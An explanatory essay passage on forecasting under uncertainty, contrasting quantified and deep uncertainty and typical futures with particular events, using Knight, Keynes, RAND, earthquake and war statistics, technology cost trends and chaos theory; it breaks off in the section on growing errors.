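# Typical futures and particular events: quantified uncertainty, deep uncertainty and what can be forecast

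## What are the two kinds of uncertainty?

Statisticians, economists, engineers and planners have all divided uncertainty about the future into kinds. One division is between quantified (or stochastic) uncertainty, which a person can express as a probability distribution using a trusted model or a record of frequencies, and what is now called deep uncertainty, which nobody can express that way. A separate division is between forecasts that describe the general course of a system and forecasts that describe one particular event.

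An official who has a region's road death totals for the past ten years can estimate next year's total within a margin, and the estimate will usually be right unless something large changes, such as the speed limit or the price of fuel. The same official cannot say who will die in the next fatal crash, or where, when or through whose mistake. The two forecasts concern the same drivers and roads and differ only in how they describe what happens. The yearly total is a typical future, meaning a coarse description (a total, a rate, a trend) that would be true of most of the ways the system could develop. The next fatal crash is a particular event, meaning a single occurrence described in detail.

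It is tempting to conclude that typical futures come with probabilities and particular events do not.

### Pilditch's claim

In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) warns that governments and companies are turning to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for help with planning, although these systems have no proven competence at the kind of reasoning it requires. That reasoning is hard for both humans and machines, he argues, for two reasons. The number of possible combinations of circumstances grows explosively as a problem gets larger, and some of the circumstances that matter are unknown and will stay unknown.

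His first example is a walker in London in November who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. It rains roughly a third of the time in that month, and the forecast for the afternoon is rain. The walker may not know which part of London the forecast covers, how accurate this forecaster usually is, or whether the rain will be heavy enough to call off the walk. The walker can ignore these uncertainties because there are only two options, a mistake does little harm, the walker has faced the same choice many times, and the weather will presumably go on behaving as it has.

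Pilditch then considers a policy-maker who asks how to protect a country against the risks of AI. Hardware, energy, the economy and regulation all affect the answer and one another, and there may be other variables that nobody has thought of. Suppose the analyst has missed half of the variables that matter. Pilditch explains why halving one's confidence in the conclusion would not correct for this. The variables interact, so the missing half may account for far more or far less than half of the probability. The analyst also has no way of knowing that half of the variables are missing.

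He writes that we may be able to infer aggregate or "typical" futures when generalisable rules produce them, and he calls this quantified or stochastic uncertainty. But he says we cannot infer a specific future event that a complex system produces, particularly if the event depends at all on what people do and believe. A complex system has many interacting parts, and we cannot work out their joint behaviour by examining each part alone. His example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive or economically valuable work. We may be able to estimate whether someone might develop it, but "we cannot predict the specific event itself (i.e., who, where, how, when)". To do that, we would have to know every surprising or intervening factor between now and then and how it would interact with everything else, and some of those factors will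 have no precedent.

On his account, even a machine with infinite computing power, which could work through all the combinations, would lack inputs that nobody has, so deep uncertainty limits how accurate it can be. He does not conclude from this that machines cannot beat people at the task. A machine's forecast can be worse than the best possible one and still be better than a human's.

The AGI example does not fit the rule neatly. Whether anyone will ever develop AGI is a yes-or-no question about a single development, not a total or a rate, and there is no obvious set of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Pilditch also lists "when" among the things we cannot predict, so on his account we cannot forecast the date of AGI's arrival, even if we can forecast whether it will arrive.

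In a footnote to the passage, Pilditch notes that specialists in planning under deep uncertainty would advise against attempting such an inference at all, because they think a reasonable decision does not require it. They would instead ask how much the possible futures differ in their implications for the decision, and look for a plan that does acceptably in many of them. These planners agree with Pilditch about the limit on prediction but think it matters less.

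### Knight's risk and Keynes's "we simply do not know"

Pilditch treats "deep", "severe", "Knightian" and "radical" as names for uncertainty that nobody can reduce to a number. "Knightian" refers to the American economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) why businesses make profits when competition ought to push prices down to costs. He argued that bad luck alone could not explain this, because a business can budget for luck that follows known frequencies. For example, a nearly constant share of champagne bottles bursts during production. The producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but enters the loss as a cost and passes it on to the buyer. Insurance turns fire losses into a regular cost by pooling many owners, since a single owner has too few buildings for the losses to even out.

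What remains is the kind of hazard that no one can budget for in this way, and Knight traced profit to it. He distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability:

- For a perfect die one calculates it from the nature of the case. Throwing the die a few hundred thousand times to find out would be absurd.
- For fire one needs records, because no reasoning from first principles will tell what share of a town's buildings will burn.
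- A manufacturer who considers a large extension of his works has neither a calculation nor a usable record. The situation is too unlike others, and he falls back on an estimate.

Knight called the cases of the die and the fire "risk" and the manufacturer's case "uncertainty". The practical difference, he said, is that with risk we know from calculation or statistics how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances. With uncertainty we don't, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that we can't form a group.

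People who cite Knight's distinction often leave out two of his qualifications. The first is that the two kinds differ by degree, since no two burning buildings are quite alike and hardly any business decision is wholly without parallel. The second is that the manufacturer does form a probability. He estimates how the extension will turn out, then estimates how good that estimate is, and acts on both. Knight accepted that the result has the form of a probability but objected to treating it as an objective measurement. So people can have a number in mind even for an uncertainty he would call "unmeasurable". Townsend and colleagues (2024) have since read him as making a still stronger distinction, in which statistical uncertainty is about what is actual and true uncertainty is about what is possible at all. On that reading, the manufacturer may not even have a list of outcomes to assign probabilities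 to, which is close to Pilditch's missing variables.

John Maynard Keynes approached the subject from logic. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he took probability to be a relation between evidence and a conclusion that the evidence supports without proving, and he thought that this support often has no numerical value. His best-known statement on uncertainty is in a later article, *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), which ranks a series of cases. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and neither is the prospect that a Victory bond (a British government bond repaid by lot) will be drawn. Life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately so. By uncertain he meant cases such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years on, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in society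 in 1970. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability in these cases, and that "we simply do not know." He added that people must still act, and that they do so as if they had made the calculation.

Keynes's examples of the calculable and the incalculable both include the general and the particular. He considered a European war incalculable, and its outbreak is a single event, but he said the same of the rate of interest and the place of the wealthy in society, which are broad descriptions of an economy. His calculable examples include both the spin of a roulette wheel and life expectancy, which is an average over a population.

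### Deep uncertainty

The definition that Pilditch quotes is more recent and comes from policy analysis. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) asked how governments could weigh consequences thirty or more years away. Few analysts attempt quantitative work at that range. They took the word "deep" from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and wrote the definition themselves. Deep uncertainty exists when the analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the right model of how the system's variables interact, the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters, and how to value the possible outcomes.

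A town deciding whether to build a bypass could meet all of them. Some residents expect the new road to draw cars out of the centre, while others expect it to attract drivers who now stay at home, so that the centre fills up again within a few years. They disagree about the *model*, or what causes what, and a more careful traffic count will not settle that by itself. If they come to agree on the model, the decision may still depend on how many people will commute by car in thirty years, and no one has a *probability distribution* for that which the others would accept. Even if everyone expects the same result, a quieter high street with fewer customers, the shopkeepers and the people who live above the shops may disagree about its *value*, that is, whether it is an improvement.

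The RAND definition includes disagreement over values because the definition describes the predicament of people who have to decide something together. Such disagreement is not uncertainty about the future in the ordinary sense, and Knight's distinction does not include it. Only the model and the probabilities matter for what one can forecast.

Under Lempert and colleagues' definition, writing out a probability distribution for the number of commuters in thirty years does not end deep uncertainty unless the analyst knows that the distribution is appropriate and the other parties accept it. Deep uncertainty is not rare, and it does not stop people from acting. A fire chief who arrives at a blaze has no agreed probabilities, but recognises the type of fire from experience and acts, often successfully. On their account, intuition becomes less reliable when conditions are new or there is too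 much information for it to handle.

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers use another pair of terms, which is easy to confuse with the one above. *Aleatory* uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is chance in the process itself. Baker's glossary entry *Aleatoric uncertainty* gives the example of a coin toss and the usual criterion that further information would not reduce the uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge. TU Delft's teaching text *Uncertainty Classification* illustrates it with a river whose width has been measured at only five points over a few kilometres. The river has a definite width between those points, but the observer doesn't know it, and more measurements will reduce the uncertainty.

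The line between them depends partly on who is drawing it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, through more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. By that standard a coin toss could change category for someone with a good enough camera and a fast enough computer. Knight had worried about the same thing: if nature is uniform, dice made alike and thrown alike must fall alike, and with complete knowledge there would be no probability left to talk about. (He sided in the end with real indeterminacy, on the ground that the calculations work.)

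The two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact in engineering practice, according to Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. Wind on a building varies by chance, but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from a limited record, so the probability model itself reflects imperfect knowledge, as Li and colleagues observe. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), an article from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, goes further and calls a strict division detrimental for many practical tasks.

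Uncertainty becomes deep when the probability distribution itself is missing or in dispute, which can happen whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. Neither the coin nor the river is an example. The coin is purely a matter of chance, and everyone agrees that the probability is one half. The river's width is purely a matter of ignorance, but that can be quantified too. At some point, according to the Delft text, it makes more sense to put a probability distribution on the width than to pay for further measurements. By contrast, gusts of wind will still be a matter of chance in 2090, but engineers may have no agreed way to estimate how often a storm of a given force will strike by then. Most deep uncertainty does come from lack of knowledge, but unlike with the river, there may be nothing to measure, because the answer depends partly on decisions that people have yet to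 make.

Pilditch's "quantified or stochastic uncertainty" therefore includes slightly more than stochastic uncertainty. Uncertainty about the width of the river, for example, is quantified but not stochastic. His argument depends on the broader sense, which covers any uncertainty for which there is a trusted distribution.

### Two contrasts in one sentence

Pilditch's sentence combines two distinctions. The first, between general and particular, concerns how coarse a description is and whether it covers many occurrences or one. The second, between quantifiable and unquantifiable, concerns the state of our knowledge. Pilditch pairs general with quantifiable and particular with unquantifiable. Those pairings are common, but uncertainty about something general can also be unquantifiable, and uncertainty about a particular event can be quantifiable.

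| | A trusted probability is available | No trusted probability is available |
|---|---|---|
| **General course** | Next year's road deaths in a region; the share of champagne bottles that burst | The world's population in 2300; the rate of interest in twenty years |
| **Particular event** | One roll of a die; the draw of a Victory bond | The outbreak of a European war, as seen from 1937; who first builds AGI, and how |

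A single roll of a die is a unique event, yet the probability of a six is one in six. Uniqueness therefore does not by itself make a case unmeasurable. Knight recognized that this limited his own remark about uniqueness. He wrote that it does not matter how unique an instance is if a real probability can be calculated for it, and that a gambler who places each bet in a different game can rely on the laws of probability as much as one who stays at the same table. He thought this exception mattered little in business, where one can rarely calculate such a probability.

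Population in 2300 is the opposite case. World population is a highly aggregate quantity, so the individual accidents that make a single life unpredictable largely cancel out. Uncertainty about the growth rate remains, and that rate depends on how many children people will want several generations from now. Starting from 8 billion, growth of half a per cent a year until 2300 gives about 31 billion people, and a decline of half a per cent a year gives about 2 billion. Neither rate is outlandish, and there is no record of frequencies from which to estimate how likely each is to last for more than two and a half centuries. The RAND study had the same difficulty over a shorter period. Its quantities were aggregates, including world population and output per person over the twenty-first century, and Lempert and colleagues chose them as a demonstration because they considered the subject full of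 deep uncertainty.

To "predict" an event can mean to name the outcome or to give its probability. We cannot name the face a die will land on, but we know the probability of each. The same is true of parts of the road example. No one can name the next person to die in a crash, but the records support a fair estimate of the chance that the victim is a motorcyclist, or that the crash happens after dark. When Pilditch says that we cannot predict who will build AGI, where, how and when, he might mean only that we cannot name the answer, or he might mean that we cannot attach a trustworthy probability to the candidates. His argument requires the second, stronger claim, because he offers the case as an example of uncertainty that does not reduce to a probability. Whether a person may put a number on a one-off event anyway, as a degree of belief, is a separate dispute.

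The connection between the two contrasts is still no accident, because most frequencies come from grouping cases, and a general description already groups them. Knight noticed that even true uncertainties show some tendency towards regularity when grouped by almost any common element, and that producers can foresee the wants of many consumers more easily than those of one. A detailed event in a complex system often belongs to no such group. But a forecaster can give a probability for a die roll without grouping it with other cases, and no available group helps with forecasting the world in 2300. If the two contrasts nearly always coincide, a forecaster could tell from the form of a question whether to trust a probability for it. If they coincide only under certain conditions, the forecaster has to check those conditions for each question, including questions about AGI.

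## When can the general course of events be estimated?

A total is usually easier to forecast than the events that make it up. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The expected number of heads is 600. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number usually differs from the expected number, is √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15.5. In about 96% of such runs, the number of heads will be from 569 to 631.

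The order of the heads and tails is far harder to predict. Any one sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a probability of 0.6^600 × 0.4^400, or about 2^-971. There are about 2^966 such sequences, and their combined probability is only 2.6%. Nearby totals, such as 597 or 608 heads, account for nearly all the remaining probability.

More tosses make the total easier to forecast but the exact sequence harder. With 100,000 tosses, the standard deviation is about 155, which is 0.15% of the tosses instead of 1.5%, while the probability of a typical sequence drops to about 2^-97,000. The share of heads settles near 60% as the tosses accumulate, which mathematicians call the law of large numbers.

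Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the sequences whose make-up is close to what one expects. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times. Only about seven in every million possible sequences have 569 to 631 heads, yet the coin produces one of them 96% of the time. The most likely single sequence, 1,000 heads in a row, is not among them. Its probability is only about 2^-737, so nobody should expect it, though it is the best choice for anyone forced to bet on one exact sequence. A forecast of a typical future is like a forecast that the number of heads will fall in this range. It holds for paths that together have nearly all the probability, even though each path is extremely improbable.

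The coin involves no deep uncertainty, since we know the exact probability of every sequence. The example therefore explains why nobody can predict which sequence will occur, but not why some particular events have no trustworthy probability.

### What the coin has that other systems may lack

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and Nassim Taleb, who is known for his writing on rare events, begin with a fair coin too. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, calculate that ten tosses give exactly five heads with a probability of 0.246, and 10,000 simulated runs agree closely with the theory. They credit two properties of games of chance: the tosses are independent, and the chance of heads never changes. A third property is easy to overlook because it is built into the game, namely that no toss can add more than one head to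 the total. In more general terms, a total is predictable when:

- the rules that produce the cases stay the same;
- there are many cases and they are only weakly linked;
- no single case is large enough to dominate the total.

The forecast depends heavily on each of these. If someone swaps the coin for a fair one after 500 tosses, the expected number of heads falls to 550, more than three standard deviations below the original forecast.

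Even a weak correlation between tosses can make the total much harder to predict. Suppose every pair of tosses has a correlation of just 0.01, because some shared influence pushes them all in the same direction. The standard deviation of the number of heads in 1,000 tosses rises from 15.5 to about 51. Adding more tosses soon stops helping. Even after a million, the share of heads would typically differ from its expected value by about five percentage points, because the shared influence doesn't cancel out.

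A single extreme value can dominate an average. The physicist's usual example is a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today, about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would record many tiny people before a giant suddenly changed the average, so the average calculated before then would be a poor guide to the average afterwards.

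### Hayek's patterns

Of these conditions, societies most obviously fail the one about weak links. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1974) borrowed Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. In unorganised complexity, we can replace facts about each element with the frequencies of its properties, as with the coin. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the elements connect, so frequencies are not enough. To predict an individual event in such a system, we would need full information about every element. Since we never have it, Hayek argued, we can make only "pattern predictions", which describe general features of what will happen but not the individual elements.

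His example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. We can't find these things out, so we can't predict the result scientifically. But someone who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one is being played and what kinds of action to expect. In the same way, economists can describe the conditions under which a market will balance demand and supply, but they cannot calculate the prices at which that will happen, because those depend on knowledge scattered among all buyers and sellers.

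This resembles Pilditch's rule that we can infer typical futures and not specific events, but Hayek's patterns are not totals like the 600 heads. His lecture is largely an attack on economists who trusted a relation between two totals, overall demand for goods and overall employment. He granted that theirs was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative evidence, but thought it false. He believed that unemployment came from a mismatch between where demand was and where labour was, which nobody could measure. He said that policies based on the correlation drew workers into jobs that would last only as long as the money supply kept growing. Whether or not he was right about unemployment, a steady relation between aggregates may depend on underlying conditions that the aggregates do not capture, and it may fail once people act on it.

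Critics often complain that pattern predictions are hard to refute. If an economist predicts that prices will adjust until everyone who wants work has it, and unemployment persists, a defender can always reply that prices haven't finished adjusting or that some unknown fact interfered. Hayek insisted that his predictions could be proved false. He said his account would be wrong if a general rise in wages, with the money supply constant, was not followed by unemployment. Yet in the same lecture he admitted that economists cannot measure how far actual prices are from the prices that would balance supply and demand, and so cannot test his theory of unemployment statistically.

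*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, offers a partial defence. Any theory with some content rules out some events, and seeing one of them counts against the theory. The paper ranks predictions by how much they exclude, from 0 for a statement with no content to 1 for a prediction that rules out every outcome but one, and it concedes that only a prediction of degree 1 leaves no room for excuses. It also raises a difficulty that Hayek left mostly implicit: scientists may lack the data to fill in their theory, but the theory may also lack relevant variables, in which case even complete data would not yield a precise prediction. These missing variables are similar to Pilditch's unknown variables, and they affect predictions of patterns as well as of events.

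The defence seems right in principle, but it helps only if the forecaster says beforehand what would count as failure. Giving a number with a margin of error does this automatically. If the coin gave 700 heads, more than six standard deviations above the expected number, nobody would still believe that it lands heads 60% of the time.

### Earthquakes

Seismology has a pattern with numbers in it. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that the number of earthquakes in a region falls off with magnitude in a regular way:

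log N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a given period, the logarithm is to base 10, a reflects how active the region is, and b measures how quickly N falls as M rises. In most regions b is near 1, so each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer.

An imaginary region where a is 5 for yearly counts and b is 1 will have about ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more (5 − 4 = 1, and 10^1 = 10), one a year of magnitude 5 or more, one a decade of magnitude 6 or more, and one a century of magnitude 7 or more. Seismologists can therefore use a few decades of small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones happen, even if the region has had none since records began. The estimate assumes that the straight line continues up to those large magnitudes.

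If the large earthquakes also occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process), we can calculate the uncertainty in these figures. In a century the region should have ten earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, with a standard deviation of about three. The chance of at least one of magnitude 7 or more within 30 years is 1 − e^(-0.3), or 26%. Real earthquakes are not independent because they trigger aftershocks, so seismologists have to remove the aftershocks from the count or model them separately.

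Official forecasts combine such statistics with measurements of how fast each fault is moving and how long ago it last broke. The US Geological Survey, for instance, estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region between 2014 and 2043. This is a reason to strengthen bridges, but the estimate covers any such earthquake in the region over 30 years, so nobody can use it to decide when to evacuate.

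Attempts to be more specific have gone badly. The best-known one concerns Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey forecast another around 1988 and were 95% confident that it would come before 1993. Scientists filled the area with instruments. The earthquake came in September 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning.

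Bakun and Lindh were right about the place and size of the next Parkfield earthquake, but they were wrong to trust a rule about timing based on five intervals, one of which was 12 years and another 32. The next interval was 38 years. Parkfield had a record of frequencies, but it was too short to justify 95% confidence.

Prediction over hours or days has been less successful, and according to the Survey, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported that satellite positioning records from before 90 large earthquakes, when added together, seemed to show the faults starting to slip about two hours beforehand. Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard then found that the signal vanished once they removed noise common to the stations. Seismologists' short-term forecasts are again statistical. After a large earthquake, they can estimate how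 many aftershocks of a given size will follow in the coming week.

Even in this well-behaved example, some totals are more predictable than others. With each step up in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times rarer but release about 32 times as much energy, so the few largest release most of the energy. The number of earthquakes in a century is fairly steady because each counts once, but the total energy released varies much more because it depends mainly on whether one or two very large earthquakes occur.

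### Wars

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson looked for the same kind of regularity in wars. He studied wars between states from 1820 to 1945 and concluded that new ones begin at a constant rate, as a Poisson process, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^(-α). *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that rare catastrophic wars are therefore not statistically special, since the same formula covers them and common small wars.

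Clauset tested Richardson's model with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They range from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War, and a new one began every 1.91 years on average. He could not distinguish the intervals between wars from a Poisson process, or the sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths from a power law with α of 1.53. An exponent that low means a very heavy tail, in which wars ten times as deadly are about 30% as common and wars a hundred times as deadly are about 9% as common.

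This matters for the claim that the world has become more peaceful since 1945. Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, a threshold that a quarter of the wars met. A large war began every 2.7 years on average between 1914 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. To test whether chance alone could produce this difference, he generated artificial histories. He kept the dates at which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, so the chance that a given war would be large never changed. In 62% of these histories, a period of 64 years or more had no more than five large wars, as the period from 1940 to 2003 did. About 11% contained a cluster of wars as violent as that of 1914 to 1939.

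So we should expect a long peace somewhere in such a record, even if the danger of war has not changed. Clauset then found that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. If there had been no large wars at all after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less.

He cautions that the test can rule out only a dramatic change in the causes of war, because there have been too few large wars to reliably detect a subtler one. He also finds the steadiness hard to explain, since population, trade, weapons and the number of states have all changed enormously. More peaceful relations in Europe may have coincided with more conflict in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, keeping the global figures level by accident.

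Other researchers think that war has declined. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) corrected the figures for battle deaths and found that an average person's risk of dying in battle fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used the same 95 wars as Clauset but modelled the sizes of all of them, not just the extreme ones, and found signs of a change, most likely in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as further candidates from other work. Since the methods disagree this much about the date, the record probably contains too few wars to settle it.

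The most direct reply, in Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's *After the Hemoclysm*, is that the standard dataset is incomplete. For the period before the early twentieth century, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. This leaves out most colonial wars and makes the nineteenth century look calmer than it was. The paper instead uses Project Mars, a newer dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950 these began at a rate of about 1.34 a year, which would give about 82 over the following 61 years. There were 49, and the probability of so few at the old rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a possible reason for the change, the paper argues that the Korean War taught the great powers that bold attempts to upset the status quo were dangerous and that they could keep a war limited.

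That is good evidence that conventional wars became less frequent, but weaker evidence about the largest ones. For wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the middle of the range, the old rate would have produced about 40 after 1950. There were 28, which is still moderately strong evidence of a decline. Well above that size, Spagat and colleagues cannot reject the hypothesis that the rate stayed the same, and they calculate that even at the middle of the range their test would probably miss a 30% fall. The evidence of a decline becomes stronger again if deaths are divided by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this makes almost any steady record look like a decline. Spagat and colleagues reply that murder rates are also adjusted for population, and that both measures are useful. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the strongest evidence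 of decline concerns the number of wars, and Clauset's doubts concern the large ones.

Recent figures have not settled whether war is declining. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since 1946, and reports that conflicts between states doubled from four to eight in a year. It gives more than 255,000 deaths, but PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that published the report, gives 245,000 in its announcement of the findings, up from 188,000 the year before. Over the same period, deaths in fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, fell to about 14,500, the lowest since 2013, according to *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026), a release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. One bad year is weak evidence about whether war is declining, for the same reason that several good decades were.

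### The cost of technologies

A quantity can keep changing while following a stable rule. For example, many technologies become cheaper by roughly the same percentage every year. This pattern is a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People now extrapolate the abilities of AI systems in a similar way. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests how far such trends can be trusted by measuring how wrong forecasts based on them would have been in the past.

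In their model the logarithm of a technology's cost moves each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the average yearly change and n the shock. An ordinary trend line treats a bad year as a temporary departure from a fixed course. In this model, called a random walk with drift, a bad year moves the starting point for every later year, so shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the squared yearly shock, is

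(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks, which would be there even if one knew the trend perfectly. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, since a small mistake about the yearly rate grows with every year one extends it. At long range this second part takes over, unless there is a long record to estimate the trend from. The formula gives these typical errors, as multiples of one year's shock:

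| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. For each past year, they used only the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To match the observed errors, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, and they chose the strength of this effect to fit those same errors. There were also signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast beyond about 11 years.

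The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, reaching 82 cents per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's model implies a central estimate of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to about $1.20 and about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper than in 2013. The range is wide but informative, and the forecast required no knowledge of who would improve the panels or how. Farmer and Lafond say that although every technology has its own story, the long-term trends are fairly consistent.

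The study began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil, maize and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1960 could not have known which technologies those would be. Nuclear power seemed a promising candidate then, and for decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The tests therefore show how accurate a trend is likely to be for a technology that keeps getting cheaper, but not how likely a technology is to keep getting cheaper.

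Wright's law, which links cost to the total number of units made instead of to time, does not forecast much better than Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that in most cases their forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### When the uncertainty is itself uncertain

Makridakis and Taleb are much less hopeful than Farmer and Lafond. They accept that we can calculate the uncertainty in a coin toss, but say that we can't in most real situations, because errors depend on one another and vary in size, very unlikely events can have a large effect, and we never observe probabilities directly, so we can't be sure which model to use.

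Their main example is the Dow Jones index of American share prices, which they compare with temperatures in Paris over the same period, 1900 to 2007. The index is an average across many companies, so the accidents of single firms partly cancel out. Shares in the bank Citigroup, for example, fell by 34.7% over about a week in September 2008 and then rose by 42.7% in two days, a wilder swing than any in the index. But share prices also fall together, and averaging does not remove these shared movements. The index moved by more than four standard deviations on 184 days, where a bell curve would give about two, and its largest move was 21 standard deviations.

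Kurtosis measures how much the extremes matter. The five most extreme days account for 38% of it in the Dow Jones record but only 3.6% in the Paris temperature record. When changes are measured over weeks or months instead of days, kurtosis falls for temperature but stays the same for shares. The fall for temperature is expected from the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many weakly linked shocks, none of them dominant, is close to a bell curve.

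The pattern of growth in share prices also changed between decades. Someone who used the average daily rise from 1900 to 1910 to forecast the next decade would have been very accurate, and might have felt justified in using the same method again. But $10,000 invested at the start of 1930 grew to only $10,334 by the end of 1939, while the same sum invested at the start of 1990 grew to $44,307 by the end of 1999. Makridakis and Taleb attribute the difference between the share price and temperature records to people, who can influence share prices and overreact to news but have no such influence over the daily temperature.

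Their conclusion that uncertainty cannot be assessed reliably in practically all complex systems is too strong. They themselves found that one could reliably estimate the error rate of a simple rule for forecasting whether it will rain in Amsterdam. That is a yes-or-no question, so no single day can dominate the error rate. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails in their forecast errors, and the spread of those errors was close to what they had calculated. The warning still applies wherever a few cases can outweigh the rest, especially when the record contains none of them. The Argentine currency held steady for ten years in the 1990s, so a forecaster with all ten years of data would have seen almost no risk before the very large jump that followed.

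Even a very general forecast can be deeply uncertain. One example is a forecast of how many people will die in battle in wars between states over the next hundred years. If wars keep starting at the rate Clauset measured, there will be about 52, give or take 7. Three-quarters of past wars killed fewer than 26,625 people each. If that proportion holds, 39 of the 52 wars would together kill about a million people at most. A single war the size of the Second World War would kill 16 times as many, and under Clauset's model the chance of at least one that large within a century is 43%.

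The total therefore depends mostly on whether such a war happens and how large it becomes. Past averages are of little use because a power law with an exponent of 1.53 has no finite average, so the observed average tends to grow as the record gets longer. The world's population limits how many people a war can kill, but 95 wars are too few to show how the tail behaves below that limit. Researchers also disagree about whether the rate of war fell after 1950. Because they agree on neither a model nor a distribution, the death toll of the next century's wars meets Lempert and colleagues' definition of deep uncertainty, even though it is a total that isn't tied to a particular country, place or date.

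## Why are particular events harder to predict?

The order of 1,000 coin tosses is unpredictable only because so many orders are possible. In real systems, particular events are hard to predict for other reasons too. Small errors grow, early success makes later success more likely, important causes go unmeasured, and people discover things and respond to forecasts. More data would help much more with some of these problems than with others. Only some of them leave the forecaster with a trustworthy probability. Pilditch thinks we cannot have one for a particular event in a complex system.

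### Small errors that grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran part of a weather simulation. He restarted it from the middle by typing in numbers from a printout, which gave 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run matched the old one at first, but the difference doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz showed that a system of only three equations can behave in the same way, even though the same starting point always gives the same result. Mathematicians call such a system chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grow into large ones.

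If an error doubles every d days, an initial error e will reach E, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, after a time of

T = d log₂(E/e)

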